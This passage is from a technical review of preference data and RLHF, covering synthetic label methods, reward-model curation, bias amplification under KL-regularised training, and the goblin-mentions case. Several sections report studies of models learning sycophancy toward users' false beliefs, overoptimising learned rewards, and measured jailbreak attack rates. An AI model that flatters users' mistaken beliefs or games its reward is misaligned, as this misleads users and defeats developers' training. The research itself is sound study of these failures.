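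The near-zero loss shows that the responses were easy to tell apart, but not which features distinguished them. The researchers tried three corrections on one version of the data, which paired human-preferred responses with the policy's own. The attack rate was 51% before any correction, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing formatting artefacts and 53% after matching the responses' relevance to the prompt. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so any of these changes could be due to chance. Each correction also left the other differences between the responses in place.

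The shortcut may not explain the whole gap between the first three rows and the last, because the rows differ in how the responses were labelled as well as in who wrote them. The first three methods labelled each response by its source, while the last used a reward model to choose the safer response. If the policy had already learned to refuse a harmful request, the first three methods would mark that refusal as the worse response, and DPO would make it less likely.

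The rows in which a reward model chose from several models' responses are a fairer comparison, because only the set of models that wrote the responses changes. In those rows, using only the policy's own responses lowered the average attack rate by 8 to 14 points. However, this result depends on how the researchers measured success. On a cruder test they also used, which looks for stock refusal phrases, the average attack rate was lower with the eleven-model pool (36%) than with the policy's own responses (54%).

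General abilities changed much less. To test them, Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of the models on pairs built from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each model's average over five benchmarks varied by no more than about two percentage points between methods, but some individual scores changed more. When one Mistral model was trained on pairs with GPT-4o's responses instead of the original UltraFeedback pairs, its MMLU score was 37% rather than 47%, while its score on a test of truthfulness was 50% rather than 39%. Because the safety results come from different versions of the models, the experiments do not show that any one model kept its general abilities while becoming less safe.

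All of these policies were trained with DPO, so the reward was implicit. Because the linear classifier's result is about the data, an explicit reward model would probably separate the same pairs just as easily. But if that model had learned only to recognise authors, it would give similar scores to most new responses from the policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the larger-model rule performed well only with DPO. That is consistent with this difference but doesn't prove that author recognition caused the result.

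A dataset can contain a useful signal even when a shortcut predicts every label. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, then repeated the experiment with the labels reversed. In both cases, recognising which model wrote each response is enough to predict every label. The trained model's benchmark average rose from 63.9 to 64.3 with the original labels and fell to 63.2 with the reversed ones. These differences are small, but they are in the direction expected if the larger model's responses were better. If the model had learned only to recognise the author, there would be no particular reason for one direction to help. With the original labels, the policy's own response was the preferred one, unlike in the three worst methods in the safety study.

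### Three ways to make synthetic pairs

The common methods for making synthetic pairs distort the data in different ways.

- **AI judging.** A model writes two responses to the same prompt and an AI judge picks the better one. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).
- **Contrasting prompts.** A model writes one response under an instruction to be good and another under an instruction to be bad. The instructions determine the label. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, introduced this method.
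- **Choosing the label first.** A model writes one response, the developer draws a label, and the model then writes a better or worse response to match. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, introduced this method.

Shen and colleagues compare the methods using a weight w for each labelled pair. This weight is the pair's probability in the synthetic data divided by its probability in ideal data, which consists of ordinary responses with correct labels. Training on the synthetic data is equivalent to training on the ideal data with each pair's loss multiplied by w, so there is no distortion if w is 1 for every pair.

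For an AI judge, the responses are ordinary and only the labels can be wrong:

w = P(judge gives this label) / P(correct labelling gives this label)

Suppose people would prefer response A 99% of the time, and the judge's labels match theirs except that 20% are flipped at random. The judge then favours B 20.6% of the time instead of 1%, so w is 20.6 for a label favouring B (20.6% / 1%) and 0.8 for a label favouring A (79.4% / 99%). The value for B is large because people so rarely prefer it, which is why mistaken labels distort training most on pairs where one response is obviously better.

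For contrasting prompts, the responses themselves are unusual:

w = [P(preferred | good prompt) / P(preferred | ordinary prompt)] × [P(rejected | bad prompt) / P(rejected | ordinary prompt)] / [2 × P(this label is correct)]

Choosing the label first changes only how the model writes the second response, so one of the two ratios in square brackets disappears. Shen and colleagues also drop the final division for both methods, arguing that presenting each pair in both orders balances the labels. But the division still matters, because changing the order does not change which response is better, and w becomes very large when the response meant to be good is worse. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that contrasting prompts can produce such pairs, because models sometimes misunderstand instructions and their output is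 partly random.

Contrasting prompts can also create shortcuts. If the good prompt is polite and the bad one is blunt, the responses may differ in tone as well as quality. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the two prompts almost identical, sometimes changing only "harmless" to "harmful". They consider this similarity more important in practice than maximizing the contrast between the prompts.

Their results show how much the choice of method depends on the quality of the judge. They had untuned LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters make the pairs, then tested the resulting reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs.

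| Model that made the data | Method | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AI judging | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | Contrasting prompts | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| 30 billion parameters | AI judging | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| 30 billion parameters | Contrasting prompts | 55.9% | 66.7% |

A reward model trained on the smaller judge's harmlessness labels did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues also had each model relabel the responses it had written under contrasting prompts. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels to the one trained on the new labels in 86.0% of comparisons when the smaller model was used, and in 54.6% when the larger one was. For story outlines, the policy trained on the larger model's new labels won 63.6% of comparisons. Both models are weak by current standards, so the label noise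 that contrasting prompts were designed to avoid is probably less of a problem with current judges.

Shen and colleagues compared all three methods using data generated by PaLM 2-L, a much stronger model. The table shows accuracy averaged over three reward models and three datasets. The original labels come from people in two of the datasets and from GPT-4 in the third, UltraFeedback.

| Source of synthetic pairs | Synthetic pairs only | Synthetic and original pairs |
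|---|---|---|
| None (original pairs only) | – | 76.8% |
| AI judging | 65.6% | 74.4% |
| Contrasting prompts | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| Label chosen first | 70.0% | 80.3% |

Adding pairs from the AI judge lowered accuracy, while adding pairs from either of the other methods raised it. The original pairs had an advantage because the test pairs came from the same datasets. Choosing the label first was only slightly better than contrasting prompts and used about 30% more tokens. Both methods tended to make the preferred response longer, but choosing the label first gave length ratios closer to those in the original data.

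Choosing the label first also prevents signs of the model's editing from revealing the label, provided the developer draws "better" and "worse" equally often, because half of the edited responses are then better and half are worse. Shen and colleagues also tested a version that always started from a good reference response and made it worse, so recognising the edit would predict every synthetic label. When they mixed these pairs with the original data, accuracy rose on two datasets, by 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points, and fell by 0.8 on the other. The original pairs may have kept the reward model from relying on the shortcut, and the reference responses were also of higher quality.

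### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the limits of existing data

Developers often combine many preference datasets, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that adding more data did not help much, even though combining datasets might be expected to dilute the peculiarities of each. They trained the same kind of reward model separately on dozens of public datasets and on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

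Liu and colleagues also tested 31 leading open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared the same base model or had very similar training data. They suspect that the main problem is preference data that is too narrow, has synthetic labels or lacks careful quality control. Their comparison cannot separate these causes, because public datasets differ in all three.

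Their solution was to collect 40 million pairs and curate them in two stages. The first stage combined human and AI labelling in eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. People checked a small set of pairs, using search engines, code execution and AI assistants where helpful, but made the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
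3. For each test pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. They retrieved fewer for pairs it got right, depending on its confidence.
4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels, and the researchers combined their votes.

The second stage needed no further human work. The researchers trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs, then used it together with the best reward model from the first stage and the AI judges to filter the remaining data. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed. For two older reward models working together, these figures were 71% and 60%.

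The process kept 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the other 14 million pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier version of the project, training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model.

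The curated data also made the reward model less sensitive to style. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, the Llama model trained on 26 million pairs was 86.5% accurate, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier model tested. But a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on the same data reached only 54.8%.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a later benchmark, showed that curation had done less to help reward models choose the style that suits a prompt. It has tasks with four answers in different styles, and prompts for which only one style is suitable. For example, a request for a legal definition calls for a different answer from a talk for teenagers. The new Llama reward model chose correctly in 68.0% of pairs, only 3.3 percentage points more than its first-generation predecessor. The Qwen version with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 70.0% of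 pairs, but picked the best of all four answers only 49.2% of the time. Filtering pairs for correct labels does not ensure that the dataset includes enough examples in which a usually attractive style is the wrong choice.

### AI feedback compared with human feedback

The safety study by Wang and colleagues found problems with synthetic data but also provides some of the best evidence for it. Its most successful method used no human labels for its pairs, and had a lower attack rate than the original human-labelled pairs for all six models, averaging 14.3% against 25.7%. Synthetic pairs can therefore work very well when the same model writes both responses. But the two sets of pairs differed in their responses as well as their labels, so the result does not show that the reward model judged safety better than people.

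Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made the first direct comparison between AI and human feedback. They kept the response pairs from existing datasets and changed only the source of the labels, so using AI labels introduced no new differences in who wrote the responses. PaLM 2-L judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers used its averaged probabilities as labels, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other, instead of treating every preference as certain. They then trained a reward model and a policy on each set of labels, and people judged the results.

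| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Win rate against the starting model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Share of responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's harmless rate was 64%. In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, and neither result differed significantly from a tie. Both kinds of feedback made responses longer, but both policies beat the starting model even after the researchers controlled for length.

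Part of this success came from using a capable judge. PaLM 2-L's labels matched human labels on 78.0% of the summary pairs, about as often as human labellers agree with one another. The smallest PaLM 2 model's labels matched on only 62.7%, yet a policy trained on them still beat the starting model 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues warn that AI labels may pass on a judge's biases and that policy training may amplify them. An evaluation of overall preference might not detect this, especially if the human evaluators shared the bias.

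In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that human checking improved a reward model more than filtering by AI judges did. In the first round, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the model's average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the score was 74.2 with filtering by AI judges and a reward model, and 79.0 when human labels guided the process. Correcting the rejected labels as well raised these scores to 74.5 and 83.0.

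The human-checked and AI-only versions differed in more than whether people checked the labels. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The improvement was 1.1 points with AI-generated notes about each pair, and 3.2 points with search engines and AI assistants as well. Much of the benefit of human checking therefore came from the tools and the time people spent on each pair. The AI-only version also kept any label that matched its own reward model's prediction, so errors shared by the label and the model would have stayed in the data.

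In the same project, existing human-labelled datasets did no better than synthetic ones. The dataset with the highest average, 69.4, was a mostly AI-labelled mixture made by the developers of an earlier Olmo model. The human-labelled HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2, and a set of 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena users averaged 61.7. The Arena votes did best on the benchmark of real human preferences, at 69.4, but that benchmark also draws on Arena votes. Liu and colleagues note that most of the other benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels, which may favour training data made in a similar way.

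Differences in design explain much of the disagreement between the two direct comparisons. Lee and colleagues relabelled pairs for three narrow tasks and had people judge the final policies, whereas Liu and colleagues filtered data from dozens of sources and measured the reward model's accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback for summaries and dialogue, and describes recent work on using a few good human labels to correct many biased AI ones. How developers combine human and AI labels seems to matter. Lee and colleagues trained on both together and saw no improvement over human labels alone. Liu and colleagues gave the AI judges human labels as examples, and the reward model scored 0.9 points higher than it did when the judges had no such examples.

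## How training a policy amplifies a small bias in the reward

A bonus that barely affects a reward model's accuracy can greatly change a policy's behaviour, because the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling the results. Suppose a share q of the starting policy's responses contain a list, every list earns a bonus b, and lists otherwise have no connection with the score. Each response with a list then gains an extra factor of exp(b/β). The rescaling affects all responses equally, so it cancels out of the odds:

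new odds of a list = [q/(1 − q)] × exp(b/β)

If labellers pick the response with a list 53% of the time, the resulting bonus is b = 0.12. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds that a response contains a list by exp(0.12/0.05), or about 11. If 10% of the policy's responses contain a list before training, the odds rise from 1 to 9, or 0.11, to 1.22, so 55% of responses contain a list after training. With β = 0.1, the factor is 3.3 and the rate rises from 10% to 27%.

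| KL weight β | Factor for the odds | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 10% | Starting rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.1% | 11% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2% | 27% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 403 | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |

In the first row, where β = 1, a policy that starts with lists in half of its responses ends with them in 53%, which matches the labellers' preference. The bonus b is the logarithm of the labellers' odds, 0.53/0.47, so exp(b/β) equals those odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.05, training multiplies the policy's odds by the 20th power of this ratio, which is only slightly above 1.

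The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty in 2026. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. The formula describes the optimal policy, but training often stops before reaching it, so a small β does not guarantee a change as large as the table shows.

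### Features that accompany a higher reward

Few features earn exactly the same bonus every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a more general result that applies to any behaviour. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For a single prompt, and with β as the KL weight (they use it for the reciprocal), the result is

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

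Both the covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/β), refer to the starting policy's responses. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the others. If a share q of the responses show the behaviour, the formula becomes

change in the rate = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the behaviour and m₀ is the average among those without it. Training multiplies the odds by m₁/m₀. A constant bonus makes this ratio exp(b/β), as in the example with lists.

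The covariance does not depend on why a behaviour and a high reward go together. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that training can amplify a bias that accompanies better responses, even though labellers do not favour the bias itself.

When optimization is weak, the change in the rate is approximately q(1 − q)/β times the difference in mean reward between the two groups. For lists at β = 1, this formula predicts a rise of 1.1 percentage points, which is almost exact. At β = 0.05, it predicts a rise of 22 points, but the true rise is 45.

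Under strong optimization, the difference in means can even wrongly predict whether a feature becomes more or less common, because exp(r/β) gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every response with a certain feature scores 1, while 99% of the others score 0 and 1% score 3. The feature has the higher mean, and at β = 1 its odds rise by a factor of 2.3. At β = 0.1 they fall by a factor of nearly five million, as the policy concentrates on the rare responses that score 3. An unwanted behaviour can become more common in the same way if a few of the responses that show it have extremely high scores.

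Best-of-N follows a similar rule:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the response in question. Only the order of the scores matters, so the effect of a bonus depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. If responses differed only in the list bonus, choosing from 16 candidates would select a list whenever at least one candidate had one, raising the share of lists from 10% to 81%. If the scores also varied for other reasons, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, choosing from 16 candidates would raise the share to only about 12%, and choosing from 64 would raise it to about 13%. The optimal policy at β = 0.05 would reach 55% in both cases. This difference may help explain why best-of-N increased formatting less than policy training did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

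Training amplifies a behaviour only if its net effect on the reward is positive. If the appearance of a list adds 0.12 to the reward but the resulting loss of clarity subtracts 0.20, the net effect is −0.08. At β = 0.05, training would then cut the odds of a list to a fifth of their starting value.

The frequency of a behaviour also changes little when q(1 − q) is close to zero, which means that the starting policy almost always or almost never shows it. A model that almost always states a fact correctly, whatever the user believes, rarely produces the agreeing responses that training would need to reinforce. But strong optimization can still make a rare behaviour common. With β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.12 would take a behaviour from one response in 10,000 to 94% of responses.

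### From labellers' bias to sycophancy

 

The theorem takes the reward as given. To explain why a reward might favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues turn to the labels. They define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. For one prompt that contains such a belief, consider every pair made up of an agreeing response and a correcting one. If p is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing response, their bias is

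B = average of log[p/(1 − p)] over these pairs

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers exactly and the reward model has learned from unlimited data, B equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus the mean reward of the correcting ones. Under weak optimization, training then increases sycophancy on that prompt if B is positive and reduces it if B is negative.

When the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, B must exceed ε/[δ(1 − δ)], not just zero, to guarantee that agreement has the higher mean reward. Here ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities, and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point, B must exceed about 0.11.

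B can be negative even if labellers usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but B is −0.09. A negative B keeps the policy from agreeing more often only under very weak optimization, because the optimal policy drops the very bad agreeing responses and produces more of the other agreeing ones. If all the corrections have the same score, the odds of agreement already rise by 35% at β = 1, and at β = 0.1 they rise by a factor of 52.

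Labellers can favour agreement with the user on either side of an issue, so balancing a dataset between the two sides would not remove the bias. They may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

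They suggest that feedback from written rules or other models could avoid biases inherited from human labellers. But their derivation uses only the label probabilities, so an AI judge that favoured agreement would have the same effect as human labellers who favoured it.

### Testing reward models for sycophancy

To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers used SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user questions the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 responses that supported the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 responses.

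The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user questioned an earlier answer. Some of the difference may come from style, because responses that support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for tone or length.

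They next tested whether these differences predicted the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by which kind of response had the higher average score, sampled new responses from a different model and selected among them with best-of-N. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. This direction is unsurprising, since the same reward model's scores were used to divide the prompts and select the responses. The result is still useful because it shows that a difference measured on specially instructed responses also held for ordinary responses from another model.

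That model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before. This fits the theory, but the PPO-trained version was a ready-made public model, so the comparison does not link the increase to the three reward models in the study.

### The smallest correction that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues also derived a change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy does, they looked for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. Developers can reach this policy by subtracting a penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief:

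penalty = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

m₁ is the average for agreeing responses and m₀ is the average for correcting ones. The penalty multiplies m₁ by m₀/m₁, which makes the two averages equal and keeps the odds of agreement at their starting value. If agreeing responses get a constant bonus b, the penalty is exactly b. The penalty doesn't change the relative scores within each group, so the policy can still learn which corrections are clearer or more helpful.

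Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. The researchers therefore also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average across a set of prompts. Both versions require a way to detect agreement and to identify prompts that contain a false belief. Users often imply their views without stating them, and a policy could learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

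The study did not train a policy with the penalty. It cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Even a perfect penalty would only keep sycophancy at its starting level, so it would not correct a model that was sycophantic before policy training.

### When the reward is exactly right

A reward model that describes people's preferences perfectly can also produce a lopsided policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model has learned this exactly, and the starting policy gives each answer half the time. The odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, training raises this ratio to the tenth power, about 58, so the optimal policy gives answer A 98% of the time. If the split is 80–20, as in an example from Slocum and colleagues, the optimal policy gives the minority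 answer about once in a million times.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a policy practically ignores minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the majority answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%.

Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagree. If A is correct, answering A 98% of the time is better than doing so 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority can remove random labelling errors. When people differ in opinion or taste, however, the policy rarely gives answers that many of them prefer. The policy may also do worse at problems that allow several attempts. If labellers favour one method of solving geometry problems, the policy may use that method on every attempt, even when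 a problem requires another.

An AI judge can remove minority preferences before training begins. If 40% of people prefer answer B but the judge always chooses A, the labels don't reflect that 40%.

The starting policy is another source of distortion. Suppose it gives answer A only 10% of the time. At β = 1, a 60–40 preference for A raises this to 14%, so the policy still usually gives the less popular answer. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family does not solve the problem.

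They also sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting policy often assigned one response a far higher probability than the other. Differences in length may be part of the reason, since a text's probability generally falls with every added token. The gap does not mean that the policy rarely expresses one of two opinions, because many different texts can express the same opinion.

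Their remedy removes the starting policy from the objective and adds a term that rewards variety:

expected reward − average of log policy(y | x)

The added term is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses. The optimal policy is now proportional to exp(r), so a 60–40 preference leads to a 60–40 policy, whatever policy training starts from.

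However, the starting policy also keeps text readable, and the new objective loses that benefit. Most possible sequences of tokens are nonsense, but the reward model still scores them, so the optimal policy sometimes produces them. In one example, a Llama model kept repeating the word "thank". OPT's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary training.

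Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the variety term only to responses to which the starting policy assigns a high enough probability, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the policies' preferences and the reward models' from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. But the Llama policy's responses more than doubled in length, its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its entropy, the researchers' own measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

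Slocum and colleagues keep the starting policy but give variety a separate weight, α. For two possible answers, the optimal policy satisfies

new odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (labellers' odds)^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary result. With α = 1 and an even starting policy, a 60–40 preference produces a 60–40 policy. In practice, quality declined when α was large, and intermediate values worked best. With α twice as large as β, a Mistral model wrote more varied stories that remained readable. Raising the sampling temperature, a common way to make less likely words appear more often, produced many non-words. If β were 0.1, an α twice as large would still turn a 60–40 preference into an 88–12 policy.

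A larger α also flattens the starting policy, which can make an unwanted answer more common. With α twice β and no preference between the two answers, an answer that started at 10% would rise to 25%.

### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

Developers often train a policy in several rounds, and the effect of a bonus can compound across them. If each round starts from the previous policy and measures KL divergence from it, every round multiplies the odds by exp(b/β) again. With b = 0.12 and β = 0.1, lists would rise from 10% of responses to 27%, then 55%, then 80%. Two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05. A later model can also pick up a policy's habits if developers train it on that policy's responses.

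OpenAI describes such a process in its investigation of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked its responses for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming.

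Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the company traced many of them to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, which makes mentions per response nearly 80 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

The reward for the Nerdy style was another likely cause, since it tended to favour the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The company does not report the size of the bonus, so we cannot use the exp(b/β) formula to predict how far the habit should have spread.

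The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion. This can happen because the same network produces the responses in both settings, so changing its weights in one can affect the other. A proportional increase also explains how the habit could spread throughout ChatGPT yet remain far more common in one personality.

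Reusing the model's responses created a feedback loop. Some of the playful responses that earned high rewards contained creature words, so the model produced those words more often. When developers then train a model to imitate such responses, the habit becomes stronger. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5 in this way. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

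OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

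The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect. OpenAI does not report training the same model without the reward, and although mentions fell after it retired the personality, removing the playful instructions alone could have caused that. OpenAI also does not say whether the reward came from a reward model trained on preference pairs, an AI judge with written instructions or something else. The case therefore shows how a biased reward can spread a habit, but not that synthetic preference labels were responsible.

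### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Several rounds of training also give developers a chance to correct the reward model, because they can collect new labels on the responses the policy now produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and stood in for the true reward. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected labels for the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, and used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy. They varied three parts of this process.

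| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to use | The latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, a combination of the scores from every round, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts | The original policy, the previous policy, or a blend of weights | The original policy was the most reliable |

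In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original kept a positive true reward even at high divergences, whichever labels the researchers used. Using all the labels gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Part of this advantage probably comes from having more data, since there were four times as many labels by the final round. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest labels alone.

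Combining reward models helped more when the models were larger. With 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or using the lowest score did almost as well as training on all the labels. Both methods require running every reward model during policy training, whereas with training on all the labels, each new reward model takes more compute to train.

The starting point mattered because overoptimized policies were hard to repair. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy with too little variety for a better reward model to improve it. Blending the weights improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the original policy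 avoided the problem but discarded whatever the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Even in later rounds, the learned and true rewards diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the original. The experiments used a KL weight of only 0.0001, so the length of training probably limited the policy's movement more than the penalty did.

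The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, because the model that supplied them also defined the true reward. Retraining could therefore correct mistakes the small reward models made on unfamiliar responses. But it would not correct a bias in the labels themselves, such as an AI judge's slight preference for lists, because every round would add more labels with the same preference.

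## Simulated robots: accurate reward models and failed tasks

In a simulator, researchers can separate faults in the labels from faults in what the reward model learns. They write the true reward as a formula, such as minus the distance between a robot's hand and its target. A script then adds up the true reward in each of two clips of behaviour and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. Every label is correct unless the researchers add errors on purpose. After training, they can compare the learned reward with the formula and count how often the robot completes the task.

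### Scripted teachers and their errors

Researchers call a labelling script of this kind a teacher. A perfect teacher is a poor stand-in for a person, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark whose teacher can depart from perfect labelling in five ways. For a clip of H steps with true reward r(t) at step t, the teacher computes a weighted total

R = sum over t of γ^(H−t) × r(t)

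and prefers clip A to clip B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(c × [R(A) − R(B)])

This is the Bradley–Terry model with two additions. A γ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight, and c sets how consistently the teacher picks the clip with the higher total. (The benchmark writes c as β, which is unrelated to the KL weight.) Lee and colleagues tested one departure at a time. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applied all five to every comparison.

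| Departure | Rule | B-Pref | Kim and Choi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Later steps count more | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.9 |
| Randomness | The teacher draws the label from the formula above | c = 1 | c = 12 |
| Mistakes | The teacher reverses the label with a fixed probability | 10% | 10% |
| Skipped queries | No label if both totals are below a threshold | Threshold above 0 | 10% of the average total |
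| Ties | A label of ½ if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Threshold above 0 | 10% of the average total |

Mistakes are ordinary label noise, and randomness produces errors mainly when two clips have similar true totals, but short-sightedness is a systematic bias. Suppose clip A earns 1 in each of its first five steps and nothing in the next five, while clip B earns nothing in its first five steps and 0.8 in each of the next five. A has the higher true total, 5 against 4, but with γ = 0.9 the weighted totals are 2.4 for A and 3.3 for B. A short-sighted teacher with no randomness prefers B every time, so repeating the query doesn't correct the error.

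Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that alternate between training the reward model and training the policy. Both performed fairly well with perfect labels, ties and skipped queries, but often did badly when the labels contained mistakes or randomness. Label smoothing did not help with wrong labels. On a four-legged walking task, ties and skipped queries gave better results than perfect labels, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model a difference that hardly exists.

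Kim and Choi used the benchmark's errors to study simulated running robots. Each scripted user preferred a certain speed and, in some tasks, a certain height or energy use. The researchers trained every user's reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of perfect held-out labels, then trained a policy on each reward model with PPO. Average satisfaction across four settings with 12 users was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with or without errors in the labels. The errors may have mattered little because all the reward models had to reach the same accuracy. When the researchers kept the same reward models but started some users' policy training from policies already trained for others, satisfaction rose to 0.38 with perfect labels and 0.36 with noisy ones, so much of the original shortfall came from policy training.

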